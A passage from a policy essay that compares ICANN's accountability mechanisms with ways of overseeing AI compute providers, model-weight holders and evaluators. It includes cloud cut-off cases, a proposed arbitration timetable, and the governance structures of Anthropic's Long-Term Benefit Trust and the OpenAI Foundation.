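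In *Does the Multistakeholder Model Work?* (2026), Mok later asked whether there was room for "regulations with multistakeholder characteristics". Governments would still regulate, but companies, engineers and civil society would have a larger part in the process. He pointed to Taiwan's AI law as a possible place to try this.

### Two favourable verdicts on ICANN

Milton Mueller's book *Declaring Independence in Cyberspace* (2025) describes the end of American control as a "moderately happy ending" (quoted by Georgia Tech). His main evidence, as summarised by the Internet Governance Project (2025), which he directs, is that ICANN has kept the internet's registries out of geopolitical power struggles. He concludes that people worried about AI should consider shared governance, industry self-regulation or new cross-border bodies before national controls, because states often use technology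 as a weapon or for surveillance.

ICANN's refusal to delete .ru supports Mueller on independence from governments. It is weaker evidence of accountability, since a body can resist governments and still miss its own deadlines. Mueller was also less confident about AI in *What the History of Internet Governance Tells Us*, an interview with Hendrix (2025). He said that states seem unable to agree on rules and that private multistakeholder bodies seem unable to impose "hard forms of regulation", and he did not know what would fill the gap.

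Mueller's *Rethinking AI Governance* (August 2025) argued that "AI" covers so many uses of computing that it makes no sense as a single thing to govern. He warned that some proposals would bring "extraordinary centralizations of power". This is a good argument against one authority for all of AI, but it does not rule out specific duties for a company that rents out chips or a body that tests models.

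*From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025) calls ICANN a "successful implementation of polycentric governance", meaning that several centres of authority share power. The paper compares ICANN with principles that the economist Elinor Ostrom found in communities that manage shared resources well. ICANN has defined groups, lets affected people help make the rules, holds regular reviews and has sanctions that go as far as removing directors.

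Harré describes ICANN's rules accurately but did not examine any disputes. ICANN's accountability review is years late, and nobody has ever used the power to remove a director. Ostrom's principles also include quick, cheap ways to settle conflicts, and Harré does not claim that ICANN has them.

Harré's model of sanctions helps explain the late reviews. In his version of the prisoner's dilemma, a player who betrays a cooperative partner avoids one year in jail. Harré adds a penalty of λk years, where k is the number of times the player has betrayed and λ is the severity of the rule. The player no longer gains from betrayal once λk is greater than 1. For ICANN, λ is zero because it faces no penalty for postponing a review, however often it does so.

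The literature review *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that many writers reject copying any single institution and that several would combine functions from different ones. ICANN's accountability mechanisms can likewise be separated, because each depends on different facts about the body it is meant to control.

### A narrow task and a general technology

In *Silicon Sovereigns*, Chesterman (2025) reviewed a book that presented ICANN as an example for AI. He objected that ICANN handles an "exceptionally narrow and easily defined category of disputes". Wolfgang Kleinwächter, a former ICANN director, wrote in CircleID's *Internet, Artificial Intelligence and the UN* that engineers could run the naming system day to day without high risk. He thinks AI needs rules much more than the naming system does, because it poses greater risks and its systems act with more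 autonomy.

ICANN is easier to judge because its task is narrow. Registries know when PTI is late with a change, and arbitrators can compare ICANN's conduct with a written mission. A commitment to "develop AI safely" is too broad to enforce in the same way, so performance contracts and arbitration would be weaker checks on a company with that task. A company that holds model weights could partly address this by making specific promises, such as completing certain tests before a release. The problem is smaller for compute providers, because their customers can measure capacity and outages. Courts can still apply the general law to a company, however broad its work is.

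Risk also varies among AI systems. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, suggested that governance like the internet's might suit AI that poses minimal risk. He thought a broad international structure like the one for nuclear technology might suit AI that is dangerous, expensive and dependent on physical assets that inspectors can monitor.

### A nonprofit without owners and companies with shareholders

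ICANN has no shareholders, so the 2016 reformers could let its users remove directors without taking that right from any owner. Investors in an AI company would have to give up some control, which makes a community veto or removal power much harder to introduce. An attorney general also has less power over an ordinary company than over ICANN, because the company has no charitable purpose to enforce.

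Shareholders in AI firms provide a check that Mueller found missing from ICANN in 2009. But they may profit from a decision that puts outsiders at risk, so they cannot stand in for the public.

Ownership has little effect on arbitration or service contracts, since any company can bind itself by contract. But someone would have to pay for outsiders to take part. Mok pointed out that domain fees fund ICANN's open participation. Without a similar levy on AI companies, participants would mostly be specialists and businesses, as Mueller warned in his interview with Hendrix.

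### One root and many suppliers

ICANN's root has no rival in practice because network operators choose to use it. According to CircleID, the long-time internet engineer Geoff Huston observed that the root's governance has rested on "trust and habit rather than law".

AI customers have more choice. Mark Datysgeld, who commented on McElroy's article in CircleID, argued that the single root made capturing domain governance feasible. Someone who dislikes the policy on an AI model can take openly published weights, retrain them and run them independently. He thought a bottleneck such as chip supply was unlikely to become tight enough to prevent this. His argument is convincing for the models he had in mind, which run on a home graphics card, but weaker for a developer who needs a data centre.

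Competition among AI firms makes the threat of replacing one more believable than the threat of replacing ICANN. But it also weakens any rule that a company accepts voluntarily, because a developer, unlike a registry under ICANN, can leave a strict cloud provider for a lax one or look for a lenient evaluator. To be effective, a rule would probably have to bind all the competitors, which usually takes a law.

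### Public records and secrets

Anyone can read the root zone file and PTI's monthly reports, but an AI company that published its weights for inspection would be giving the model away. SiliconANGLE notes that companies train leading models inside data centres where outsiders can see little, which makes it hard to check whether the companies follow agreed rules. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) says that even a project dedicated to safety research might struggle to get enough access to models.

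Secrecy weakens public disclosure the most. It also makes a community veto or a volunteer review less useful, because people would have to judge matters they could not see. Secrecy hinders officials, judges and arbitrators less, since they can study documents in confidence. Evaluators can publish their methods and name their funders even if they keep their test questions secret.

Compute is easier to inspect than weights because chips and buildings are physical. Vermeer found that effective governance has tended to focus on physical assets. Inspectors could count a provider's chips, but they could not tell from the count what the chips were doing.

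### Slow decisions and fast releases

Harré notes that AI systems can adapt within milliseconds, while people take days or weeks and institutions months or years. A company that released one new model a month would release about two during a ten-week veto process, six during an arbitration that met ICANN's six-month target, and 30 during a case as long as Afilias's first one over .web. By then, the ruling might concern a model that hardly anyone still used.

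Speed therefore weakens arbitration, vetoes and reviews on a fixed schedule. Ho and colleagues expected that even a body created to set AI standards would have trouble keeping up. Requiring outside consent works better, because the company has to wait for it and critics keep their chance to object. A company in a hurry would press for quick approval, though, so the people giving consent would need enough time and information to refuse. Reviews could also begin when a company releases a major model instead of on fixed dates. Speed is less of a problem in overseeing compute providers, since data centres change more slowly than models.

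### Mistakes that cannot be undone

If someone wrongly deleted .org from the root zone, PTI and Verisign could restore it, although users would suffer in the meantime. But nobody can recall a model's weights once people have copied them. Datysgeld pointed out that openly published weights are already on hard drives around the world.

AI firms cannot recall model weights once they have released them publicly, which weakens every mechanism that acts after release, including court orders. It also strengthens the case for requiring outside consent before a release, and for emergency orders that pause a release while arbitrators hear a dispute. ICANN's power to refuse the .org sale in advance is therefore a closer precedent than its arbitration cases.

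A company can withdraw a model that customers use over the internet without receiving its weights. Anthropic withdrew two models in June 2026 after a US government order and had restored one by early July, SiliconANGLE reports. A compute provider can reconnect a customer, and an evaluator can correct a report. Because these actions can be reversed, arbitration is more useful in such cases, though it may come too late for a hospital that lost its service or a buyer who relied on a false test result.

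### What to expect from each mechanism

The ratings below are expectations drawn from these differences and from ICANN's record.

| Mechanism | Compute providers | Holders of model weights | Evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing the operator | Strong if customers can move and others have spare capacity | Weak: customers can switch models, but the holder keeps the weights | Strong if another evaluator can get access to the model |
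| Outside consent before a decision | Moderate: suits a sale of the company or the disconnection of a whole country | Strong if a law or contract requires it before weights are released | Weak: whoever gives consent could suppress a bad result |
| Community veto and removal of directors | Weak: shareholders hold the votes | Weak unless shareholders give up some control | Moderate for nonprofits |
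| Outside arbitration | Strong for wrongful disconnection, if arbitrators can act quickly | Weak after a release; moderate if arbitrators can stop one | Moderate: arbitrators can order a new test |
| Complaints to the body itself | Moderate: can correct simple mistakes | Weak: the company would judge its own release | Moderate: can correct factual errors |
| Public disclosure | Moderate: covers capacity and outages but not customers' work | Weak: needs inspectors who work in confidence | Strong for methods and funding |
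| Periodic reviews | Moderate: data centres change slowly | Weak unless a major release triggers one | Moderate if reviewers can repeat some tests |
| Public officials and courts | Strong: buildings and chips are hard to hide | Strong before anyone copies the weights, weak afterwards | Moderate: can punish fraud, but might press for a particular result |

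## Companies that control computing power

OpenAI and Anthropic depend almost entirely on a few very large cloud companies for their computing power, according to Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the AI industry. Some of those companies, including Google and Microsoft, also develop AI models, so a developer may have to rent computing power from a rival.

### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The estimate converts each chip into a number of Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip, based on maximum speed, so it only roughly reflects how useful the chips are. It also misses some owners. Google leads with about a quarter of all the computing power sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*. Google designs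 most of its own chips, while the other four rely mainly on Nvidia. Nvidia gets about half of its data-centre revenue from four or five customers, according to Epoch AI.

These figures measure how much computing power each company owns, which differs from how much customers can rent. Google divides its chips among its own research, its products and its cloud customers, and Epoch AI presumes that Meta's AI teams mostly use Meta's own chips. Epoch AI also points out that the leading AI labs do not use most of the world's AI computing power. A lab that lost its provider could therefore look elsewhere, but others are already using much of that capacity. New suppliers will struggle to catch up with the largest cloud companies, which Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects will spend $770 billion on capital projects in 2026.

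### What a provider can do to its customers

When chips are scarce, providers decide who gets them. In April 2026 The Information reported that Microsoft and other providers were diverting chips to their own teams or to bigger customers, while startups competed for the rest at higher prices. A provider can hold back a smaller company this way without breaking or ending its contract.

Providers also set the terms of use. For example, when a cloud company runs a developer's model inside its own products, the developer may be unable to switch the chips running that model to its research, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*.

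A provider can see how many machines a customer uses and for how long, but it may not look at what they process. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some cloud and AI services used by an Israeli military unit after the *Guardian* reported that the unit stored recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft said it had checked its own business records and had not read the customer's content.

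Finally, a provider can cut a customer off. According to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, Amazon's standard cloud contract lets the company suspend a customer "immediately upon notice" if it reasonably determines that the customer's use poses a security risk. The August 2026 version on ConductAtlas also allows this for a material breach of the contract. Workday, which sells business software, promises a reasonable warning or time to fix a breach before it ends a contract, unless the breach justifies ending it at once.

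The cut-offs described below involved ordinary cloud and office services, not AI chips. They are still good evidence because the same companies rent out AI chips and can suspend the customers who rent them.

### Google Cloud and Railway

On 19 May 2026 Google Cloud suspended the account of Railway, a company that hosts software and databases for about three million users. According to Railway's *Incident Report* (Khanduri and De Arkland, 2026), an automated Google process had wrongly suspended the company, along with many other accounts, without warning. Railway filed an urgent request at 22:22 UTC and had its account back seven minutes later.

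The outage lasted about eight hours anyway, because Railway's disks, machines and network connections each had to be recovered separately. Railway also ran customers' software at Amazon and in its own data centres, but the system that directed traffic to that software was at Google. When stored copies of that system's directions expired, the software kept running but nobody could reach it. InfoQ's *Google Cloud Suspends Railway's Production Account, Causing Eight-Hour Platform-Wide Outage* (2026) reports that users could not reach even their database backups.

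TechRadar's *We are livid and still trying to get all the details* (2026) gives "suspicious activity" as the reason for the suspension. According to InfoQ, Google had not publicly explained it, so outsiders cannot tell whether the automated process wrongly flagged Railway's traffic or responded to something one of Railway's users had done. Railway's report is also inconsistent, since it puts the suspension at 22:20 but says its engineers identified it at 22:19. Google's logs could resolve both questions, but Google has no duty to show them to anyone outside the company.

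### Nayara and the International Criminal Court

The European Union imposed sanctions on the Indian refiner Nayara Energy on 18 July 2025. Russia's Rosneft owns part of Nayara, which has about 8% of India's refining capacity. Microsoft then cut off services to Nayara because of the sanctions, according to Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025). On 28 July Nayara said it had asked the Delhi High Court for an interim order. S&P Global reports that Nayara complained of Microsoft's "unilateral interpretation" of the sanctions and said it had lost access to its own data.

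The court gave Microsoft formal notice of the case that day. On 30 July, before the hearing, Microsoft restored email, Teams and other services, according to Rediff (2025). Nayara announced that the case had ended in its favour, but Thyagarajan, in *Nayara Energy withdraws plea against Microsoft after services restored*, reports that the company withdrew it. The judge allowed Nayara to return to court if the problem recurred. No court decided whether European sanctions required an American company to cut off an Indian customer. Microsoft said that it was discussing continuity of service with the EU (Lokmat Times, *Microsoft restores services to Russian oil firm Nayara Energy after court case*, 2025).

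In February 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on the International Criminal Court's prosecutor, Karim Khan, who later lost access to his Microsoft email account. Techzine reports that Microsoft's president denied the company had stopped services to the court itself. The court decided to switch to openDesk, an open-source alternative, according to Scottish Legal News' *ICC to ditch Microsoft following US sanctions*.

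On 9 October 2026 the United States extended the sanctions to the whole court. It also licensed certain telecommunications and business software dealings with the court, according to Mr. Sanctions' *October 9, 2026* (2026). In August, *General License No. 12* (2026), from the US Treasury's sanctions office (OFAC), had allowed 30 days to wind down dealings with a group of newly sanctioned people. Governments can therefore include time for an orderly exit in their sanctions, and a provider can ask for it before disconnecting anyone.

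Three of the court's judges are suing the US government to overturn the sanctions on them, according to MLex's *International Criminal Court sanctioned by US as judges fight blacklisting*. When a provider applies a sanctions order, the customer's real dispute is with the government, unless the provider has misread the order, as Nayara alleged. In that case, the customer needs someone who can correct the provider.

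### The public rules that already apply

The EU's Data Act, which began to apply in September 2025, gives cloud customers the right to leave their provider. The provider can demand at most two months' notice. It then normally has 30 days to complete the move, or up to seven months if 30 days is technically unfeasible, and must keep the service running in the meantime. From 12 January 2027 it may not charge for the switch. These rules help customers who plan their departure, but not those who lose their service overnight, and they do not require any other provider to have chips available.

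Banks and insurers in the EU have extra protection under the Digital Operational Resilience Act. In November 2025 the EU's financial supervisors named 19 technology suppliers as critical, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The supervisors can inspect these suppliers and penalise them for withholding information, but they can only recommend changes to a supplier's practices. If a supplier refuses, national regulators can make banks stop using it, but only as a last resort. This threat is weaker because carrying it out would also hurt the banks.

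In July 2025 an inquiry by Britain's competition regulator found that Amazon and Microsoft each had 30–40% of the British cloud market, and that technical barriers and data transfer fees made it harder for customers to switch providers. It recommended a further investigation that could lead to binding rules for both companies. That November the European Commission began examining whether the two companies' cloud services should come under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law for the most powerful platforms.

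In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to regulate AI systems in use, discusses Egan and Heim's argument for identity checks on customers that develop advanced AI. It also reports the objection that capable models with published weights can run outside the big clouds, where such checks would miss them. Identity checks would make providers accountable to the government and give them more information about their customers, but customers would get no new way to question a provider's decision.

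### Exit rights need a ready substitute

Performance contracts like PTI's would suit compute providers. An exit right is harder to use because another operator must be ready to take over, as with the IANA functions.

The German software company SAP agreed in November 2025 to keep Microsoft's cloud services running for government clients of its Delos Cloud if foreign sanctions cut them off, according to Bloomberg Government's *SAP to Keep Microsoft EU Cloud Running If Trump Orders Shutdown* (2025). The pact covers only government clients, so a startup that trains models would have to find its own substitute.

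Railway had three sources of computing power and still went down when one failed, so a list of alternative suppliers is little evidence of resilience until someone has tested switching off the main one. Backups kept with the same provider can also be inadequate. In 2024, an Australian fund would have lost everything it stored with Google Cloud if it had not kept a copy elsewhere, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund’s infra* (2024). Google's copies in other regions did not prevent the deletion.

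Large AI developers would find it hardest to switch providers. They may need thousands of connected chips at once, and they would have to adapt their software if they moved from Google's chips to Nvidia's. If a big provider failed, many customers could also need spare capacity at the same time. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) reports that a Microsoft outage in November 2026 affected police departments, schools, governments and OpenAI. For customers with reserved chips, a contract that obliges the old provider to keep those chips running until the move is complete would be more useful than free data transfer.

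### Votes, complaints and publicity

A community veto would be difficult to introduce, partly because shareholders elect the directors. Customers would also be voting on one another's supply, since in a shortage a chip that goes to one customer is unavailable to the others. Basing votes on spending would give the biggest customers formal control over an allocation that already tends to favour them, and if each account had one vote, a company could gain votes by opening more accounts. Published rules on who gets scarce chips first would help smaller customers more, because they could then show that a provider had broken those rules.

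Complaining directly to the provider can work better than ICANN's record suggests. Google restored Railway's account within seven minutes of Railway's request, and no outside body could have acted that fast. But Railway had an account manager at Google to call. A provider could promise every business customer access, at any hour, to someone with the authority to reverse a suspension.

Providers could also publish how many business accounts they suspend, on what grounds, how many suspensions they reverse and how long reversals take. These totals would not reveal any customer's secrets. After a serious mistake, outside engineers could examine the automated system that made it, which would be more useful than a general review every five years. Financial supervisors in the EU can already inspect the critical suppliers, so they could do this for systems that banks use.

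Courts are a strong check on a provider with staff and property in the country. Microsoft restored Nayara's services two days after the Delhi court's notice, though its talks with the EU may also have contributed. But a small company may not be able to prepare a court case in a day, and its contract may send disputes to a court or arbitrator abroad.

### A review of cut-offs within days

Independent arbitrators could fill this gap if they had the power to restore a service while hearing the case. ICANN's six-month target would be too slow. Haranas cites an estimate that a high-impact outage costs a business an average of $1.85 million an hour, which would come to about $133 million over three days.

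The procedure below would apply when a provider suspends a customer, ends a contract early or withdraws chips the customer has reserved. The last column applies it to Nayara's dispute, assuming Microsoft had kept the services off.

| Day | Step | Nayara's dispute |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The provider cuts off the service and states its reason, the rule it relies on and whom to contact | Microsoft cites the EU sanctions |
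| 1 | A senior employee who did not make the decision reviews it | Microsoft keeps to its reading of the sanctions |
| 2 | The customer files a case, and the provider sends its evidence | Nayara shows that it cannot reach its own data |
| 3 | One arbitrator, on call, decides on interim restoration | The arbitrator restores whatever the sanctions clearly allow |
| 10 | Both sides file full arguments | They argue over whether the sanctions cover this service |
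| 17 | Three arbitrators confirm or cancel the cut-off | They rule on that question |
| 20 | The provider complies or appeals | Microsoft restores the rest, or appeals |
| 30 | An appeal panel gives a final ruling and publishes its reasons | Other sanctioned customers learn where they stand |

The arbitrators could not order Microsoft to break the law. EU sanctions apply to EU companies and to business done at least partly in the EU, so the arbitrators would have to find out which Microsoft company supplied the service and from where. If this was still uncertain on day 3, the arbitrator could order Microsoft to preserve the data and to ask the authorities at once for permission to hand over a copy. An order to restore "access" would be too vague, since Railway regained access to its account hours before its service worked. The order should name the machines, data and connections the provider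 must restore.

Several of ICANN's failures suggest further rules. The arbitrators must be in place before the first case, whereas ICANN took years to appoint its standing panel. They must be able to issue orders that bind the provider and to cancel its decisions. If the provider misses a deadline, service should resume automatically unless an arbitrator finds a danger to others, so that the provider doesn't gain from delay. Customers should keep their right to go to court, which the applicants for .africa and .web had to give up. Losing bidders for a domain can use ICANN's process to buy time. To discourage customers from doing the same, they should have to keep paying for the service, and any interim order should expire on day 17 unless the arbitrators renew it.

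A levy on providers and a small filing fee for customers could pay for the panel. Providers could write the procedure into their contracts, and some customers would prefer a provider that did. But customers have little bargaining power when computing power is scarce, so a general right to review would probably need a law, or large buyers such as governments that insist on it.

The procedure would do little for a startup that asks for chips and never gets them. The startup has no service to restore, and to give it chips, an arbitrator would have to take them from another customer. That complaint belongs with competition authorities, unless the provider has broken its own published rules on allocation.

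### Fast cut-offs and security

Providers will object that they sometimes have to act within minutes. An attacker may be using rented machines to break into other systems, or may have taken over an honest customer's account. A provider that had to wait for an arbitrator would let the attack continue and might share the blame for it.

The objection is a good reason not to require a hearing before a provider urgently cuts off a customer, and the procedure does not require one. The provider acts first and explains why on the same day. It can show sensitive evidence to the arbitrators in confidence, and withhold from the customer any details that would help an attacker.

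A provider can also limit how much access it cuts off. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggests that providers could apply graduated sanctions, which increase in severity, to the users of shared computing power. A provider might first block traffic from one machine, then freeze the account's passwords, and suspend the whole account only if those steps fail. Broad cut-offs harm bystanders. In June 2026 the owners of a European data centre, nLighten, switched off racks of servers without warning after Dutch authorities had raided it over suspected breaches of sanctions on Russia, and several VPN services failed, according to BFM.ru's *VPN-сервисы испытали серьезный сбой из-за действий нидерландских властей* (2026). The raids may have been justified, but the shutdown also affected people who used the VPNs lawfully.

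The harder decision comes on day 3, when the arbitrator might restore a dangerous customer by mistake. Let *p* be the probability that the cut-off was wrong, *C* the harm to an innocent customer of staying offline until the ruling, and *S* the harm to others if a dangerous customer returns. Restoring the service does more good than harm, on average, if:

*p* × *C* > (1 − *p*) × *S*

Suppose *C* is $10 million and *S* is $40 million. The arbitrator should then restore full service only if the cut-off was more than 80% likely to be wrong. Suppose instead that the customer could have its data back but not run any programs. If this spared an innocent customer $5 million of harm and exposed others to only $1 million, the arbitrator should order it if the cut-off was more than about 17% likely to be wrong. These figures are invented, and an arbitrator could only guess at the real ones, but the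 example shows why partial restoration will often be right when full restoration is too risky.

The harm a pause does also depends on the type of work. A developer can usually save a training run and resume it later, so a two-week pause causes delay and expense but does not destroy the work already done. A hospital that uses a model to read scans may not be able to wait two hours. If the provider has credible evidence that a training run is meant to produce something dangerous, the arbitrator should preserve the saved work and leave the chips off until the full ruling. The customer should not be able to download the partly trained model in the meantime, because a later ruling could not retrieve the copy.

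## Companies that hold model weights

Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their leading models on machines they control and sell access to the models over the internet. At each company a separate body chooses some or all of the directors, much as the Empowered Community designates ICANN's. At Anthropic this body is a trust of up to five people, and at OpenAI it is a charitable foundation.

### A public purpose in the charter

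Both companies are public benefit corporations under Delaware law, so their directors must balance a stated public purpose against stockholders' financial interests and the interests of people the company affects. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, commits it to developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

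Directors of an ordinary company have less freedom than those of a public benefit corporation. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the law professor Stavros Gadinis gives the example of Elon Musk's bid for Twitter. Musk offered so much that the directors would have breached their duties by refusing, even if they had thought him the wrong owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed that concern against the price.

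However, few people can enforce the duty. Delaware lets only stockholders sue over it, not customers or people harmed by a model. In a listed company, the stockholders need 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's closing price of $88.91 on 20 November 2026, an investor needed about 22,500 shares to sue. The directors also have a strong defence if their decision was informed and free of personal interest. Experts told ABC News that the company has wide leeway in deciding how to measure its benefit to society. The choice of directors therefore matters more in practice than the wording of the purpose.

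### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. It says in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that it wanted trustees with no financial interest in its success, who could weigh the public's interests alongside those of stockholders. The trust holds a single Class T share, which gives it no claim on profits but lets it elect and remove a majority of the board.

*Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the final prospectus of November 2026 puts that majority at four of seven directors. Filling one of the four seats requires an additional approval, so the trust may be able to fill only three on its own. The trust has five trustee positions, one of which was vacant when Anthropic filed the prospectus. The trustees appoint new trustees by majority vote, after giving notice to a committee of Anthropic's board. Trustees serve one-year terms, which can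 be renewed without limit.

When Anthropic announced an earlier appointment, it wrote that the trustees choose new members "in consultation with" the company. Directors the trust elected can therefore comment on who joins it. This is a weaker version of the circular arrangement Mueller criticised at ICANN, where two committees appointed some of each other's members. Users, governments and outside researchers have no vote.

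Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, names the four trustees in office in October 2026. Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs a global health charity, and Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank. The others are Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". None of the four is known mainly for work on AI safety, so the description is fair. Trustees who only choose directors don't need technical training, but they would need good advice to notice if those directors missed a safety problem.

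*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that, according to Anthropic's S-1, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026) nevertheless reports that the trust can stop company decisions. Both can be true if the trust acts through its directors. Under the charter in force before the share sale, Anthropic had to warn the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model. The trustees could then press the trust's directors to block the transfer, or replace those directors.

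The trust can lose its board majority when a seat is vacant. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous loops (2026), counted three directors elected by the trust and three elected by stockholders in early October 2026. The trust's fourth director had resigned in May, and the trustees had not replaced him. The charter let the chief executive break ties, so the trust's three directors could not outvote the others even if they all agreed. A deadline for filling vacancies would have reduced this risk.

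### How stockholders can change the trust

A supermajority of Anthropic's stockholders can change the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent, according to lawyers who worked on the trust (*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance). The required majority grows over time, because the lawyers expected the company to need a firmer commitment as its technology became more powerful. They called the trust "a kind of modest experiment", and this failsafe gives stockholders a way to correct it if it turns out badly.

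The essay *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* raises the objection that stockholders might use the failsafe whenever the trustees became inconvenient. It also quotes a provision that lets the company, and groups of large, long-standing stockholders, enforce the trust agreement. The public, whose interests the trustees are supposed to weigh, has no such right. In October 2026 loops complained that the agreement was still unpublished, so outsiders could not check how large a majority the failsafe required.

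The share sale changed who could form such a majority. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in November. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reports that, before the sale, the company asked its existing shareholders to approve a special share for its founders. The seven co-founders hold this Class F share through a jointly owned company. The share carries 50.1% of the general vote however many other shares Anthropic issues, so the co-founders elect the three directors whom the trust does not choose.

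The founders' voting power far exceeds their financial stake. Lichtenberg reports that each owns about 240 million ordinary shares, and that a separate block of 846.8 million shares is about 5% of the company. That implies a total of about 17 billion shares, of which the founders together own about a tenth. If most of the founders cannot agree, the Class F share votes in the same proportions as the public's shares. The Class F share lapses once the joint company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

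Employees receive another special class of shares, which lets them vote on a few matters. Mowshowitz reads the S-1 as allowing the founders and employees, the people the trust is supposed to check, to overrule it if they act together.

Anthropic's share classes limit capture by its suppliers. Amazon and Google own 14.6% and 13.4% of Anthropic, according to Zinner, but their shares carry no general vote. Both also sell Anthropic computing power, so votes would have given them influence over a customer whose models compete with their own. They still have rights under their supply contracts, although Zinner found no evidence that suppliers had used them to pressure the company.

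### OpenAI's foundation and two attorneys general

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and later created a for-profit subsidiary under the nonprofit's control. In December 2024 it proposed to end that control. It abandoned the idea in May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it is based. In October 2025 both officials accepted a different restructuring. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of a new public benefit corporation, and Microsoft about 27%. The foundation has a special right to appoint and remove the company's directors, so its control does not depend on the size of its stake.

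Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, set out the main terms in her *Statement of No Objection* (2025):

- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only its mission, and not the financial interests of stockholders.
- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the foundation. It can require safeguards or halt the release of a model, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release.
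- The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits on the foundation's board but not the company's. He may attend the company's board meetings as an observer.
- Within a year, at least two of the foundation's directors must have no seat on the company's board.
- The attorney general receives advance notice of significant changes in governance.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, signed a separate memorandum of understanding, and OpenAI agreed to stay in the state. As with the sale of .org, officials had the most influence while a large transaction awaited their decision. They still supervise the foundation as a charity, but they would now have to start a new dispute to get another concession.

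The first term is stricter than the ordinary duty of a public benefit corporation because it removes profit from the balance. The committee's power is also closer than anything at ICANN to a check on an irreversible decision about technology. But it works like the Empowered Community's veto rather than its approval power, so a release goes ahead if the committee lacks the time or information to act. If each major release required the committee's written approval, inaction would block the release instead.

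The foundation's independence is the weaker part of the settlement. When the terms took effect, Kolter was the only foundation director without a seat on the company's board. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, sat on both. Having two separate directors is an improvement, but most of the foundation directors who would judge the company's board could still be members of it.

### The removal and return of Sam Altman

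OpenAI's nonprofit board had already used its strongest power once, on 17 November 2023, when four of its six directors dismissed Altman. They said he had not been consistently candid with them but gave the public no examples. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor and its supplier of computing power, offered jobs to Altman and to any staff who followed him. Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave, according to Fortune (2026). Within five days the board had agreed to take Altman back, and three of the four directors who had voted against him left.

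Fortune attributes the dismissal partly to safety concerns. A review by the law firm WilmerHale, which OpenAI summarised in March 2024, found that the cause was a breakdown of trust, not worries about product safety. The firm was working for the new board, so its finding is not conclusive. On either account, the directors had full legal authority to dismiss their chief executive but could not make the dismissal last.

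OpenAI's board depended on staff who could leave together and continue much of their work at Microsoft, which had broad rights to OpenAI's technology and the machines to run it. Many employees also had money at stake in an upcoming share sale that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. The directors had no lasting successor ready, and no public explanation that might have won over some of the staff.

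ICANN's procedure for removing directors is slower, but its public forum would have exposed these weaknesses before anyone voted. A company may not be able to discuss a complaint about its chief executive in public for weeks. Its directors could still prepare their reasons, choose a successor and plan how to keep the staff before removing the chief executive.

Anthropic's trust cannot dismiss the chief executive directly. It would have to act through its directors, who would face the same threat of a walkout. If Mowshowitz's reading of the S-1 is correct, Anthropic's employees would also have a formal way to join the founders against the trust, whereas OpenAI's staff had to threaten to resign to get a similar result.

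### Compared with the Empowered Community

| | Empowered Community | Long-Term Benefit Trust | OpenAI Foundation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the power | Five groups with different interests | Up to five trustees, who choose their successors | The foundation's directors, most of whom also sat on the company's board in October 2025 |
| Power over directors | Must appoint the groups' nominees; can remove all but the president | Chooses and removes four of seven | Chooses and removes all of them |
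| Who can start its use | Any individual can petition one of the groups | Only the trustees | Only the foundation's directors, or its safety committee for a release |
| Who can abolish it | The board, but only with the community's approval | A supermajority of stockholders, without the trustees' consent | The foundation's own board could try, after notice to the attorneys general, who could go to court |

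ICANN's Empowered Community is much harder to abolish than Anthropic's trust, but it is also harder to use. ALAC could not find one ally in 2025 or 2026, whereas three trustees who agreed could replace a director without consulting anyone else. The trustees' ability to act quickly suits an industry in which models change every few months. But ALAC could at least file a petition, which ICANN had to publish and which gave the other groups a reason to answer. A researcher who thinks that Anthropic's trustees have overlooked a danger can only write to them, with no right to an answer. The companies could keep a small body that can act quickly and also give a defined set of outsiders the right to a public answer within a fixed time.

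### Too much protection or too little

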